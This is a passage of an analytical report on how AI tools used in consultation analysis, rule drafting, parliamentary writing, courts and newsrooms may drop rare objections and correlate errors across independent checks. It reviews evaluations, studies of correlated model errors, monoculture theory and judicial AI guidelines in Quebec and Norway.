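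The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives a better idea of how much seeing a tool's labels influences analysts. The department's similar tool scored 0.75 against labels analysts had assigned without seeing its output, and 0.93 against labels they produced by amending its output. The two tests used different questions, so automation bias may explain only part of the gap. Even so, 0.75 is the safer estimate of how closely the tool matches independent human judgment.

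### What happens to rare objections

Reading every response should help a model find unusual points. The Department for Transport advises analysts who work by hand to build their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If one response in 500 raises an objection, a random sample of 200 has only about a 33 per cent chance of including it (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰).

But a tool can identify an objection and later drop it. In the Scottish evaluation, reviewers used the label "Other", for points missing from the list of themes, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which means Consult had recorded no reason where the reviewer saw one. Reviewers added some of the "Other" labels by mistake or because they needed somewhere to put negative comments. When they looked again, though, they often found that the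 missing theme had been in Consult's original long list and was dropped when the list was shortened.

The checks on Consult give little weight to such losses. Makinson and colleagues treat the ranking of themes as the main driver of policy recommendations, and found that reviewers' changes hardly affected the ranking. The benefits evaluation also compared rankings, but left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses. On a question with 5,000 responses, up to 249 people could make the same objection without affecting the comparison.

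Reviewers in the benefits evaluation marked 4.5 per cent of responses, or about 3,200, as raising something outside the list. Incubator for AI reasonably takes the low rate as reassurance that the list missed no common theme. The rate was also almost identical for people with and without a disability, which is reassuring. But a rare objection can still be decisive. If three hospital doctors point out that assessment notices go to patients' homes while the patients are on a ward, the small number of doctors doesn't weaken the point. The transport department's tool lists rare themes separately, as "golden insights", and the department accepts in its guidance that a more common theme isn't necessarily more important to a decision.

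Readers can see an even narrower range of views. The Independent Water Commission (2025) published only the five most common themes from the 361 answers to one open question, and the fifth appeared in 9 per cent of answers. Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and campaign groups had sent in other formats. An unusual argument from an organization therefore had a better chance of reaching an expert than one from a member of the public.

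The Government Actuary's Department's *Half a million words analysed by AI* describes how actuaries used ChatGPT to reduce about 50 of the largest responses, which came from experts, to one or two paragraphs per question. An actuary who read the summaries could recognize a technical error, but she would have to return to the original response to find a missing point.

A Canadian consultation provides some evidence on whose views are lost. The government received 64,600 answers from 11,383 people about its AI strategy, and used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify common themes. The law professor Michael Geist criticized the resulting report in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026). In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared embeddings of 5,253 sets of answers with the six sentences of the official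 summary on each of two topics. He counted people as excluded if their answers' similarity to the nearest sentence was more than one standard deviation below average.

By this measure, the summaries excluded 15 to 17 per cent of people. That total means little, because about 16 per cent of values in any bell curve fall below such a cut-off. The differences between groups are more informative. The summary on trust excluded 88 per cent of people in a group that distrusted technology companies and their oversight, 33 per cent of those who rejected AI, and nobody in a group that discussed how to build public trust.

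The summaries seem to have kept doubts about how to use AI but lost objections to using it at all, a narrower pattern than Mahajan's conclusion that exclusion is concentrated among dissenters. Only 0.7 per cent of a group sceptical of AI in education fell below the cut-off. On the other topic, the published counts imply that at most about 2 per cent of the group that doubted AI's trustworthiness did. Dissent also can't explain all of the exclusion, because one group that supported regulation had a 50 per cent exclusion rate.

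Some of the loss may come from how it was measured. Short responses and those in certain styles scored lower, and an angry sentence and a formal one can differ even when they make the same point. The baselines are people's own responses or averages of them, and none is a summary that officials wrote without AI. Officials might have left out the same objections, because responses opposing the promotion of AI do little to help a government decide how to promote it.

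English law requires decision-makers to take consultation responses conscientiously into account, as The Consultation Institute explains in discussing AI. DSIT says it is still working out how to reconcile AI with this duty. If a summary of responses leaves out an objection, a court can consider the omission only if somebody notices it. The person who made the objection is the most likely to notice, but she may not read the summary or be able to afford a lawyer.

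### Drafting rules and memos

In late January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes seen by ProPublica, Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". He also said the rules didn't have to be very good: "We want good enough." According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, the department first presented the plan to staff in December 2025. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) writes that officials apparently believed AI could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

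AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) adds that Gemini wrote a draft within minutes at a December 2025 demonstration, but that the output often lacked content the law requires. These reports describe the plan at its start, so they can't show how much of any later rule came from a model.

Lawyers can check a draft rule for legally required text, but they have no checklist for spotting alternatives that the model never suggested, such as a cheaper safety device or an exemption for small operators. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, invites comments and responds to the important ones before issuing the final version. Manufacturers, unions and safety groups want different things, and all have strong reasons to look for gaps. Public comment is therefore a better check on a proposed rule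 than a claimant's own review is on a refusal of benefits.

Public comment is a weaker check if the agency issues rules faster than others can study them. Speed was one of the plan's main attractions, and Zerzan reportedly said, "We're flooding the zone." A safety group with three lawyers can't examine ten proposals as closely as it can examine two. If the group uses a model to keep up, and the department uses another to summarize the comments, an alternative missing from the draft could go unmentioned at every stage.

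Everyday memos get less outside scrutiny than regulations. At its peak, 5,330 British officials used Redbox, a government-built tool for summarizing documents and drafting briefing notes. The UK government stopped developing it because commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot were available, often within existing software contracts. Parliament has been running a pilot in which some MPs use Copilot to summarize reports and correspondence, according to PoliticsHome. Because both institutions buy their office software from the same company, an official could draft a report with the same product that an MP uses to decide what to question in it.

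### Press releases and parliamentary speeches

Officials now commonly use language models to write public text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates that the share of model-assisted text in United Nations press releases rose from 3.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1 per cent in the third, and reached 13.7 per cent by the third quarter of 2024. In 2024, the share was 11 to 14 per cent for UN country teams in most regions and about 20 per cent for those in Latin America and the Caribbean. Newspapers often reuse press releases, so some of this text probably reaches readers under a reporter's name.

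The evidence on speeches in the British Parliament is weaker, because much of it is phrase counts. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members in the Commons of reading out text from ChatGPT. He pointed to the opening "I rise to speak". An analysis by the *Pimlico Journal* found a sharp rise in that phrase. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons*, the same analysis found large increases in "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating" since ChatGPT's release.

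None of these expressions is new. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* notes that an MP first used "I rise to speak" almost 200 years ago. About half of MPs entered the Commons for the first time in 2024, and newcomers may prefer a stock opening or copy one another. But the Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many colleagues use tools like ChatGPT every day for correspondence and speeches.

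Written motions provide better evidence because researchers in Sweden and Scotland trained detectors on thousands of them, which should reduce the risk of mistaking parliamentary language for AI text. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports that AI use in motions at Westminster had quadrupled in four years and that none of the MPs who used it had disclosed it. In Sweden's last parliamentary session, about 300 motions, or almost 10 per cent, contained passages written with AI, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*.

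These figures measure only wording, and party briefings made speeches repetitive long before chatbots existed. A model has more influence when an MP asks it what is wrong with a bill than when it words a speech, since its answer may determine which weaknesses Parliament discusses.

### Whether officials' judgments become more alike

The evaluations of government tools asked officials to label consultation responses, not to recommend a policy, but they allow a rough comparison of how often people agree with and without a shared starting point. In DSIT's early test of Consult, two policy advisers who labelled responses by hand agreed 62 per cent of the time. In the benefits evaluation, two reviewers who started with the same themes already ticked chose identical themes 65 per cent of the time. If a shared starting point strongly reduced disagreement, the gap should be larger. However, the tests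 used different consultations and lists of themes, and people choose identical themes less often when the list is long.

Officials who agree on themes may also recommend different policies. Two officials may accept that 60 per cent of respondents oppose a proposal but disagree about whether to go ahead. To test how a model's summary affects recommendations, a department could give some officials the summary and others the full responses. Each official would then recommend a policy and explain why, without talking to the others. If the summary group gave fewer distinct reasons, that would be evidence of convergence, especially if their recommendations also left out objections missing from the summary.

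### Templates and unstated defaults

Governments have good reason to want officials to write and reason alike because, as with judges, differences that depend only on who handles the case are hard to defend. Departments therefore use template letters and standard lists of questions, and senior staff approve important documents before they go out.

One of Consult's reviewers told Makinson and colleagues that the tool "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent", because people bring their own preconceptions to the responses. Departments previously had no standard process for analysing consultations, so a common tool could remove some arbitrary variation.

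A template and a model produce uniformity in different ways. Suppose the template for refusing a disability benefit includes the line "State why the claimant missed the assessment and what we did to find out". An official wrote that line, and colleagues can read it and argue about it. A claimant's lawyer can ask for the template and point out that the official who handled the claim ignored the line. If the line is missing, a court or inspector can identify the gap, and amending the template once will change every later letter.

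A model asked to draft the same refusal also tends to include some facts and leave out others, but no document lists these tendencies. It might mention the reason for a missed assessment when the official asks for a "fair" letter and omit it when she asks for a "short" one. The supplier can change these tendencies by updating the model, and the official may not notice. DSIT lists the opacity of commercial models as a risk and says officials should combine Consult's output with their own expertise.

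Consult has features of both. The team has published its code, and officials can amend the list of themes much as they would a template. In Scotland, officials replaced a single theme for all legally protected characteristics with a separate theme for each. Anyone who reads the list can see that change, but it is harder to see why the model treated two topics as similar enough to merge. The themes missing from the Scottish evaluation may have been lost in that merging.

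Officials also have to use their power to amend the themes. The Scottish reviewers found approving themes exhausting, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process wouldn't work on a larger scale. Afterwards, the reviewers thought they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less. The Department for Transport advises staff to concentrate on checking the themes and treats formal review of individual labels as optional. This is a sensible use of limited time if the tool is accurate, but it leaves more of the analysis to the model's defaults.

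Templates can go unexamined for years too, and an official may follow a bad one without thinking. A department can turn some of a model's defaults into written rules by adding the template's questions to the model's instructions. But it can add only questions that somebody has thought to ask, so the line about missed assessments would have to come from an official, a claimant or a court that had already noticed the problem.

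## What shared errors do to separate checks

How much protection separate checks give depends on how often each one makes mistakes and on how often they make the same ones.

### Three checks on one decision

Suppose a benefits file contains a fault, such as the overlooked hospital letter, and an official, a judge and a reporter all examine it. Each misses the fault with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability *p*³. With *p* = 0.1, that is one fault in 1,000.

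Now suppose that in a proportion *c* of cases all three in effect share one judgment, because the same summary has settled the matter for each of them. In those cases they all find the fault or all miss it, and in the remaining cases they judge independently. The probability that all three miss it is then

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*³.

With *c* = 0.3, this is 0.0307, or about 31 faults in 1,000. The values of *p* and *c* are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real officials, judges and reporters.

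*c* is also the correlation between any two checks' errors. Two checks both miss the fault with probability *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*², compared with *p*² if they were independent. The difference, *cp*(1 − *p*), is the covariance of their errors. Dividing it by the variance of each check's errors, *p*(1 − *p*), gives the correlation, *c*. A study that reports how strongly two reviewers' errors correlate therefore estimates *c* for those reviewers.

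A shared assistant might also make each person more accurate. The table shows the results if the assistant halved everyone's error rate. It also includes a majority vote, which fails when at least two of the three people miss the fault.

| | *p* | *c* | All three miss | Majority misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no assistant | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.028 |
| Shared judgment, no gain in accuracy | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.0307 | 0.050 |
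| Shared judgment, errors halved | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0151 | 0.020 |

Even though everyone is twice as accurate, all three miss the fault together about 15 times as often as before, while the majority vote improves. In this example, the assistant improves the vote as long as *c* is below about 0.49, but it makes the three separate checks more likely to all miss the fault once *c* exceeds about 0.02.

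Independence helps much more when one objector is enough to stop a mistake than when a majority is needed. If three people each miss a mistake with probability 0.1 and one objection is enough, the check fails only when all three miss it. Independence then cuts the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.001, a factor of 100. A majority vote fails when just two of them miss it, so independence cuts its failure rate by a factor of less than four. A vote therefore has less to lose from shared errors, and an assistant's gain in accuracy can outweigh that loss. Panels of appeal judges vote, but an official, a judge and a reporter do not. Evidence that an assistant improves a panel's decisions therefore doesn't show that separate institutions can safely share it.

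Shared judgment also spares people some needless disputes, because anyone who can object to a decision can object wrongly. If each of the three wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound decisions, and they do so independently, 27 per cent of sound decisions draw at least one objection. With *c* = 0.3 and errors halved, the figure is 11 per cent. However, a needless hearing usually does less harm than a wrongly refused benefit.

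The calculation also assumes that all three people examine every case, but many refusals never reach a judge, let alone a reporter. Suppose that claimants appeal one refusal in five and no reporter gets involved. Without the assistant, faults survive in 8.2 per cent of cases. With a shared assistant that halves errors and brings *c* to 0.3, they survive in 4.3 per cent. When few people appeal, an accurate first decision matters more than an independent review.

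### People already make the same mistakes

*c* probably shouldn't start at zero, because some cases mislead almost everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares how often three people were all wrong with how often they would all have been wrong if they were equally accurate but made errors independently. The ratio was 39 for people labelling images, and 2.7 for both forecasters and people judging emotions in video clips.

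The value of *c* implied by these ratios depends on how often people are wrong. In the three-check model, a ratio of 2.7 means that *c* is about 0.02 if each person errs 10 per cent of the time, but about 0.32 if each errs 40 per cent.

The value of *c* without an assistant can reverse the conclusion. If unaided officials, judges and reporters already had a *c* above about 0.14, an assistant that halved their errors and raised *c* to 0.3 would make them better checks on one another. To assess an assistant, we therefore need to know both *c* and how much the assistant raises it.

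### How often models make the same mistakes

If professionals use different companies' models, *c* depends partly on how similar those models are. There is good evidence that the models write similar things, although Schaeffer and colleagues showed that part of the similarity Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same request. When models from three companies edited students' essays, they also moved the essays towards the same side.

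But similar text is a poor predictor of shared mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests with their mistakes on ten unrelated tests. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs whose open-ended answers were most similar in meaning scored 0.141, and the least similar pairs scored 0.139.

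A different measure tracked shared mistakes better. Tieman and Markou used a file-compression program, which saves space by finding repeated patterns, to estimate how much structure two models' texts had in common. After they adjusted for the mix of characters, the pairs with the most structure in common scored 0.167 for shared mistakes and those with the least scored 0.086. Neither result gives a value for *c*, but they are a reason not to use Jiang and colleagues' similarity figures as that value.

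*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models in pairs on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

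These percentages describe how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They aren't estimates of *c* either, because *c* describes how often both are wrong. Both matter to a check. If an official and a judge uphold a refusal for incompatible reasons, a reader may notice that something is wrong, but matching reasons look like confirmation. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they had one model mark other models' answers. It scored less accurate models too highly because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

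Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give the closest estimate of *c* for current models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to choose the better of two answers and counted a choice as an error if it differed from the reference label. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average correlation between errors was 0.56 on a general set of 400 pairs and 0.60 on 300 pairs about safety. Using models from different companies made little difference. On the general set, the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

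Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of independent judges,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 count as about 1.4. On the general set, the three models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93 per cent of the time. Independent judges of that accuracy would have reached about 98 per cent. On the safety set, the vote did slightly worse than the average model.

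The correlation may be too high, though, because a wrong label counts as an error by every model that answers correctly. Suppose that 3 per cent of the labels are wrong and each model makes independent mistakes on 5 per cent of the pairs. The models would appear to be wrong about 8 per cent of the time, close to the observed figure, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.33, even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference, but they tested this on weaker models, whose own mistakes far outnumbered any in the labels.

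The highest published figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, is less informative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. He defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If one model puts the probability of yes at 60 per cent and another puts it at 55 per cent, their errors are +0.60 and +0.55 when the answer is no, and −0.40 and −0.45 when it is yes. Because both forecasts are compared with the same outcome, even forecasters who never share a source can have highly correlated errors on this measure.

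*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement between models depends on what researchers count as independent and on which models and questions they compare. In Hossain and colleagues' results, for example, the correlation between models' mistakes was 0.56 among three leading models, 0.21 in the main group of ten judges (five smaller models with two prompts each), and 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller one. All these tests gave models a definite choice, and none measured whether models leave the same fact out of a summary, which is the mistake that matters in the benefits case.

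### From models' mistakes to people's

A professional who sometimes rejects what a model suggests will share fewer mistakes with colleagues than the models share with one another. Suppose that two people each adopt their model's judgment in a proportion *a* of cases, independently of each other, and otherwise rely on their own. If everyone has the same error rate, then

*c* = *a*²*r*,

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' errors. If both people use one model that always gives the same answer, *r* = 1, and each must adopt its judgment in 55 per cent of cases for *c* to reach 0.3. With different models and *r* = 0.56, each must do so in 73 per cent.

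Even much lower reliance could weaken the checks. If *p* = 0.1 and an official, a judge and a reporter each adopted the same model's judgment in 20 per cent of cases, all three would miss about 2.7 faults in 1,000 instead of 1.

How often people adopt a model's judgment probably depends on the task. For omissions from a summary, *a* could be close to 1 even among careful people, because they have no judgment of their own about facts they haven't seen. But the correlation *r* may be below 1 even with a single model, since models in the newsroom tests dropped different facts when they rewrote a story for different audiences.

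One trial found that assistance made people's mistakes less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked medical trainees to look for lung cancer in 30 scans. The AI in this study analysed images and didn't write text, and it was right about 25 of the scans. The researchers grouped trainees into committees of three and compared the accuracy of their majority votes with what independent errors would have produced:

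| | Average trainee | Committee | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| AI while examining the scans | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

Shared errors reduced the performance of the unaided committees by 5.1 percentage points and that of the assisted ones by only 2.3. This is probably because the AI corrected many mistakes that the trainees would otherwise have shared, and the trainees often rejected its wrong advice. They disagreed with 67 per cent of its incorrect diagnoses and 23 per cent of its correct ones. They could also examine the part of the scan that the AI had marked, whereas someone reading a summary can't examine a letter that it leaves out.

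The same trial raises a concern about checks that need only one objector. The assisted trainees were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms, but they caught only 71 per cent of the cancers, compared with 79 per cent for unaided trainees. The published results don't include how often all three members of a committee missed the same cancer, so we can't tell whether assistance made that more or less likely.

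Spiro looked outside an experiment for signs that people had absorbed models' errors. He took 179 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but also towards the correct answers. Once he separated the two shifts, the models' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

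### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, so the second firm can't have the candidate whom the first has hired. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, who makes independent mistakes, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem needs two conditions:

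- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the runner-up in that ranking.
- The firm that chooses second gets a better candidate on average if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. By the first condition, if one firm uses the algorithm, the other does better with its own recruiter than with the algorithm's next choice. The proof then raises the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. By the second condition, a firm with a recruiter does better if its rival also uses a recruiter, so both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm than if both did. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm has a reason to adopt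 it whatever its rival does, although both end up worse off than if neither had.

The conditions hold in the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates if errors in their scores follow a bell curve. But Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors in which the first condition fails, and in another standard model sharing a ranking makes no difference. The loss can be modest, about 4 per cent in one of their examples, and a much more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off.

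*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies this result to courts by analogy. The analogy is loose because the theorem depends on one firm's choice removing a candidate from the other's options. An official and a judge examine the same file, and evidence that one finds is still available to the other. The theorem fits newsrooms better. If two newspapers ask a model which official report deserves an investigation, the one that starts later may settle for the model's second choice when its own editor would have found a better story.

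Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. They point out that human recruiters share biases too, and that a firm can profit by looking for good candidates the common algorithm has overlooked. A single algorithm could also combine several independent assessments. In their hiring simulations, an algorithm that did this chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

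The argument about profit applies to only some of the professions. A reporter who finds what everyone else missed has a scoop, and a claimant's lawyer who does so may win the case. But an official who reopens a refusal because of an overlooked letter mostly gets extra work. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and correct. Similarly, fixing a shared assistant once could prevent the same omission in many offices, but someone would have to notice the omission first.

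### What keeps shared errors rare

Opposing parties are the most obvious protection against shared errors. A claimant's lawyer has a strong reason to look for the hospital letter, and the claimant already knows that she was in hospital. If a lawyer working independently finds half of the faults that the other three miss, the failure rate in the earlier example falls from 0.0151 to about 0.0075. This protection depends on the claimant having a lawyer who doesn't start from a summary by the same assistant.

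Different evidence also helps. A judge may hear the claimant speak, and a reporter may interview her neighbours or a member of the agency's staff, none of whom appear in the file. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* offers some support for this from a forecasting tournament. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training, but teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so the difference could have another cause. Still, the results suggest that officials and judges can safely learn similar methods if they don't get their information from the same place.

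The three professions also ask different questions. An official asks whether the claimant met the conditions, a judge asks whether the decision was lawful, and a reporter asks whether the case is part of a wider problem. A judge who asks an assistant what the agency did to find out why the woman was absent is more likely to learn about the letter than one who asks for a summary. The benefit of asking different questions disappears if all three start with a general summary and ask only about what the summary contains.

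Finally, not everyone uses an assistant. Fewer than a quarter of the federal judges who answered the survey used AI every week, and about 9 per cent of newspaper articles contained text that a detector attributed to AI. One person who works independently makes a large difference. Suppose the official and the judge share an assistant, with *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.3, while the reporter works without it and misses 10 per cent of faults. All three then miss about 1.7 faults in 1,000, compared with 15 if the reporter uses it too.

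AI writing assistants don't affect everyone's writing in the same way. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that among researchers who used GPT, men's abstracts became more like GPT's in style, while women's showed no significant change. This is evidence only about style, and uneven use will offer less protection against shared errors if more people adopt the same tools.

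### Evidence across professions

None of the studies of courts, newsrooms and government offices measures whether these professions are becoming more like one another, and a brief search of preprints found no study that does. Sourati and colleagues collected 880,000 texts from several fields, but their results concern variety within each kind of writing. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compared separate groups and found that scientific papers from other countries became slightly more like American ones after ChatGPT's release, by about 0.5 per cent in engineering and 0.2 per cent in the social sciences. But the papers were all written by researchers, and the study measured language rather than judgment.

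Researchers could make a similar comparison of refusals, appeal judgments and news reports about the same cases, but an experiment with planted faults would be more informative, because it could estimate *c* directly. Suppose that officials and judges examine the same 1,000 files, that each group misses 100 of the faults, and that both miss 37 of them. Then

*c* = (0.037 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3.

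If their errors were independent, both would miss only about 10. With 200 files, the expected numbers would be about 7 and 2, and chance could easily hide the difference, so the experiment would have to be large.

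## Rules and working methods meant to keep judgment independent

Institutions have to tell their staff how to use AI long before anyone finishes an experiment of that size. Quebec's courts did so in 2026, after *La Presse* reported that one judgment cited decisions that didn't exist, raising the possibility that the judge had used AI. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode helped create a sense of urgency among judges.

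### What Quebec's courts allow

On 31 August 2026, the heads of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed joint guidelines, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines are recommendations, and they do not encourage judges to use AI. The courts advise against using it for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome, or drafting any part of the reasons. With precautions, a judge may use it to:

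- correct, rephrase or translate text she has already written, except a draft judgment
- arrange facts she has already identified into a chronology
- summarize a document or testimony in strictly descriptive terms
- find information in a specific document
- do administrative work unrelated to judicial reasoning.

She must check everything against the original source and leave out confidential or identifying information.

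Under the guidelines, judges may use AI to edit text, but they should not submit draft judgments or notes on current cases. The permission therefore mostly covers texts such as speeches and training material. A grammar edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as one did in a student's essay about self-driving cars, but a judge who follows the guidelines would not expose the reasons for her decisions to that risk.

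The rule on summaries is weaker. The courts let a model help only with descriptive selection, which reports what someone said or wrote, and not with normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible. But a two-page summary of a 300-page file has to leave out nearly everything, and choosing what to leave out is a judgment about relevance even if the summary contains no opinion. In the benefits case, a summary could omit the hospital letter and still count as descriptive. The rule works better for a single witness statement, because a judge can easily read all of it.

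For now, confidentiality may protect judges' independence more than this distinction does. The courts note that very little material connected with a judge's deliberations is safe to submit to an AI tool. If the courts acquired a secure tool of their own, as the guidelines anticipate, judges could submit whole files, all to the same tool.

The Superior Court of Québec has already tried something similar, as described in its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). In the trial, 22 volunteer judges used nine specialized assistants built with Microsoft Copilot. One of them, a writing assistant, accounted for 479 of the 893 sessions. The court blocked the assistants' access to the web and to the model's general knowledge, and configured them to refuse to draft judgments or summarize long texts. These limits reduce the effect of the model's leanings because they leave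 it fewer choices to make. However, a common tool also means that more judges use the same model.

In the final survey, 84 per cent of the 19 judges who replied said the assistants had been useful without undermining their autonomy or judgment. This is weak evidence of independent judgment, because most people in the autocomplete experiments did not notice the slant that shifted their views. The court measured use, satisfaction and accuracy, but did not test whether the judges' texts became more alike. The writing assistant scored an average of 9.8 out of 10 for keeping the meaning of ten test texts. But if it seriously distorted one text in 20, a sample of ten would include no distorted texts about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

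Two other parts of the guidelines affect convergence more directly. Under the first, judges should not use AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could influence a decision unless the parties have had a chance to respond to it. This addresses the overlap between checks, because a lawyer can challenge a source only if she knows about it. The second, an optional checklist, recommends against using the tool unless the judge has first formed her own analysis and kept a record of it, which could limit the model's effect on her reasoning. Neither provision addresses what happens when many judges use the same model.

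The guidelines also apply only to judges. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* found that only three of the courts it surveyed had rules for how law clerks may use AI. A judge can therefore follow every recommendation and still start from a memo that a clerk wrote with AI.

### Norway, the Associated Press and a British department

Norway's court administration has proposed more permissive guidance. *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026) describes the draft, which would let judges use AI to summarize the facts, improve their language, check consistency and create templates for new cases from earlier ones. The templates and consistency checks are meant to make decisions more uniform. That could reduce arbitrary differences between judges, but templates built from earlier judgments could also repeat their omissions in later ones.

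In October 2026, the Norwegian bar association warned that such uses could influence judges through automation bias. It argued that a well-written and apparently balanced draft can set the premises for the later analysis, even if the judge meant to use AI only as a tool. The association opposes using AI to assess evidence, apply the law or write reasons. It might accept language editing only after the judge has completed the text and its legal content. It also wants mandatory controls and clear requirements for transparency and traceability.

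The association's order of work would prevent a model's draft from shaping the decision. But unlike Quebec's rule, it would let a model edit the finished judgment, so a grammar correction could change the reasons. With software that marks every change, the judge could compare the two versions and catch any sentence whose meaning had been reversed. She couldn't check a summary this way, because she has no earlier version of her own.

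The bar association is worried about the effect on a single judge, but the same mechanism could also make separate checks less independent. If several judges receive drafts from one model, they may all start from the same premises. Traceability would help a court detect this by letting it look for the same premise in different judges' drafts.

Newsroom rules focus on a different danger, inaccuracy. In August 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat a generative model's output as unvetted source material and not to use it to create publishable content. This rule is sensible for accuracy and keeps the model's phrasing out of stories, but it offers little protection against omissions in the output.

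The British Department for Transport's guidance for its consultation tool is mainly about checking that themes and labels are accurate. The model tends to favour common points, but the tool also lists rare themes separately. This list could limit convergence by making an unusual objection easier for an official to notice, though it doesn't help an official who receives only the main themes.

Many policies also require that a person make the final decision. Draft Council of Europe guidelines, for instance, include the principle that AI output in courts is never binding. Such rules settle who is responsible, but a nonbinding suggestion can still influence that person. The people whose views shifted in the autocomplete experiments were free to reject every suggestion, and warning them about the bias did not help.

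### Deciding before consulting a model

Some judges already decide a case before they ask AI for help. For a report summarized in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, researchers interviewed 13 American judges who had adopted AI early. Those who had tried using it to draft opinions did so only after deciding the case themselves. Several said they treated it like an intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew.

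Experiments in other fields suggest that this order makes people more independent, though it may have drawbacks. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify problems in X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer than the others, but they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Forming a view first may therefore protect people from a model's mistakes but make them less open to correction by other people.

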